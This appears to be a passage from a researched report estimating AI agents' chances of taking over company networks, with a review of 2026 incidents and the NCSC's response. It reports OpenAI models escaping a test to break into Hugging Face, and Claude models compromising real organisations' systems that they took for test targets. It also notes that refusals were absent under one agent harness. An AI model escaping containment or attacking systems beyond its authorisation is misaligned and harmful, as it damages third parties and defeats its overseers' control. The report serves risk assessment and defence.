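The high result is about nine times the low one. The three factors' high-to-low ratios are 1.5, 3.3 and 1.8, which multiply to about nine. The last column compares the logarithms of these ratios so that the shares add up. Changing one factor at a time from its low value to its high one ranks the factors in the same order. The chance of success rises from 10% to 34% if only the attacker's reliability changes, to 18% if only the defenders' factor changes, and to 15% if only the share of networks with a path changes.

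The human success rate is a lower bound on the share of networks with a usable path, because a tester who fails may only have run out of time. If 90% of the networks that Rapid7 tested had a path, its testers completed about three-quarters of the possible attacks, and the low case rises from 10% to 13.5%. An attacker who can find unknown flaws also has paths that most human testers would never try, so for the best models the share of networks with a usable path is probably close to 100%.

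The low value for completing the path comes from a model that AISI tested in April 2026, and newer models do much better. The high value comes from one small network. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply that GPT-6.2 Astra's reliability on Zero Energy is above about 78%, by the same method that gave 88% for 23 human successes. This is weak evidence about its reliability on a different network, where the only path might run through a payroll program the model has never encountered.

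No published figure gives the chance that nobody stops the attack, so the values used here are assumptions. If an attack includes ten actions that someone could notice, a value of 0.9 means about a 1% chance that somebody steps in at each action, since 0.99¹⁰ is 0.90. A value of 0.5 means about a 7% chance at each. Even 0.5 may be too high for a well-run company. Rapid7's clients who were watching noticed its testers about two-thirds of the time. If they had always stopped the testers short of their goal, the factor would have been 0.33 and the low case about 7%.

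The factors also depend on one another, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. For example, if half of the companies attacked are careless and half are careful, the three chances might be 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 at the careless ones, where 81% of attacks would succeed, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 at the careful ones, where 5% would. Attackers would succeed 43% of the time overall, but multiplying the average factors gives only 29%. The second figure is too low because careless companies, where attackers get most of their successes, are easy in all three ways at once.

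Each retry makes the model more likely to complete the path but also more likely to be noticed.

The calculation assumes that the attacker is already inside the network. Rapid7's testers got from the internet to the internal network in 20% of tests and Positive Technologies' testers in 96%, so the chance of success for an attacker who starts outside has a wider range, from 2% to 86%. If outcomes were independent, an attacker with footholds at ten companies would take over at least one of them about 65% of the time, even with the low case's 10% chance at each.

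### AI agents inside real companies

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It reached a limited set of internal datasets and several logins that the company's services used. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

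Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test and attacked a real company. According to the security news site The Record, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and chose Hugging Face as a useful target. They got in with stolen logins and a second unknown flaw.

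SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how a malicious dataset exploited the software that processes datasets and gave the agent control of a machine. The agent then collected the logins it found there and used them to move between groups of servers over a weekend. This resembles an ordinary internal penetration test, in which a tester at the furniture maker would move from the clerk's laptop to the print server.

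Full domain control doesn't seem to have been the goal, and the published accounts describe clusters of servers rather than a Windows domain. The incident is still relevant to all three factors. A path existed at a technology company with its own security staff, and the agent completed enough of it to reach internal data. The staff responded only after the agent had obtained the data and logins.

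The agent also left many traces. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 attacker events, according to Elastic, which sells monitoring software. Elastic says the attack path is familiar and its existing detection rules already cover this kind of behaviour, but an agent that can do this much in a weekend leaves staff little time to respond. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

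Anthropic then looked for similar cases in 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. It found three incidents in which Claude had compromised the production systems of real organisations, the earliest in April 2026. According to The Record, the models had found an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake, and thought these systems were part of the exercise.

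Three in 141,006 isn't a success rate, because in most of those runs the model presumably never tried to attack anything outside the test. The known intrusions prove that AI agents can get into real companies, but we can't calculate a success rate from them either, because failed break-ins rarely attract attention.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most used basic methods such as trying exposed logins, though the models that escaped from OpenAI's test used previously unknown flaws. This fits the argument that real networks are easier to break into than ranges.

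The British government has tested how its bodies could safely use the most capable AI models for cyber defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes the trial, which was led by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI also took part, according to Intertek's *Putting Frontier AI to the Test* (2026). The purpose of the trial wasn't to take over a domain, so it can't help estimate an attacker's chances. It may eventually affect the third factor if such models help staff respond faster.

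| Case | Network | Defenders | Full domain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, 2025 | University, about 8,000 mostly Unix-based machines | IT staff who knew about the test | Not measured |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July 2026 | A company's production servers | Staff who detected the agent after it had reached data and logins | Apparently not the goal; not reported |
| Anthropic's models, April 2026 onwards | Production systems of three organisations | – | Not reported |
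| UK government trial, 2026 | Public-sector systems | The AI models were there to help them | Not the goal |

### How the National Cyber Security Centre read the range result

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. According to the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the progress of the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

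The NCSC's detailed assessment was more cautious. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its warning that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. But the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, two British sets of security requirements. It doesn't estimate the proportion. It also expects that defenders could detect such attacks, though detection would help only if they responded in time.

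This assessment is close to what the calculation suggests. Weakly protected companies almost certainly have usable paths to domain administrator, and the best models can probably complete many of them. A company can still quickly improve how its defenders respond, but that response has to work at night as well as during the day.

Access to the best models also limits attackers. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. A criminal who can't get around the safeguards can't count on the 100% in the high case. How well safeguards hold may depend on how someone uses the model. In the university experiment, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code refused to take part when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, but Lin and colleagues saw no refusals when ARTEMIS used the same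 model.

The NCSC doesn't expect this limit to last. It thinks models that anyone can download will probably have comparable abilities during 2027, because AISI's work suggests they trail the leading models by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so a lag of that length would end between March and May 2027. The NCSC adds that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

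Much of the centre's advice is about preventing attackers from gaining a foothold. It wants organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be on the internet and to install updates on the rest within hours rather than days. That would reduce the chance of an attacker getting into the furniture maker's network. An attacker who still got in would find the clerk's reused password and the administrator's login on the print server, which is why the centre also recommends stronger logins, removing unsupported software and practising incident response.

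Direct objections to the range result mostly concern the test conditions, especially the missing safeguards and defenders. Thesis9 argues that the result doesn't show that a person with the public version could break into a real company. AISI accepts those limits but calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models can probably do more than one range can show.

McKerchar, who writes for Sophos, made a broader sceptical argument before Zero Energy. He considered the Hugging Face intrusion mainly a failure to contain a test, and argued that the security basics of the past three decades still determine whether an attack succeeds. Reports of actual attacks give him some support. In November the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).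 The attackers combined cheap, freely available models with software originally built for authorised testing.

Good basic security should therefore still stop many of the attacks that companies face now. But plenty of companies don't have it, and testers have been finding weak passwords and old servers for years. Zero Energy is also a problem for McKerchar's argument, because its builders got most of the basics right and the Astra models still took it over every time they finished a run. Its most important gap was that it had nobody to disconnect the attacker's machine.
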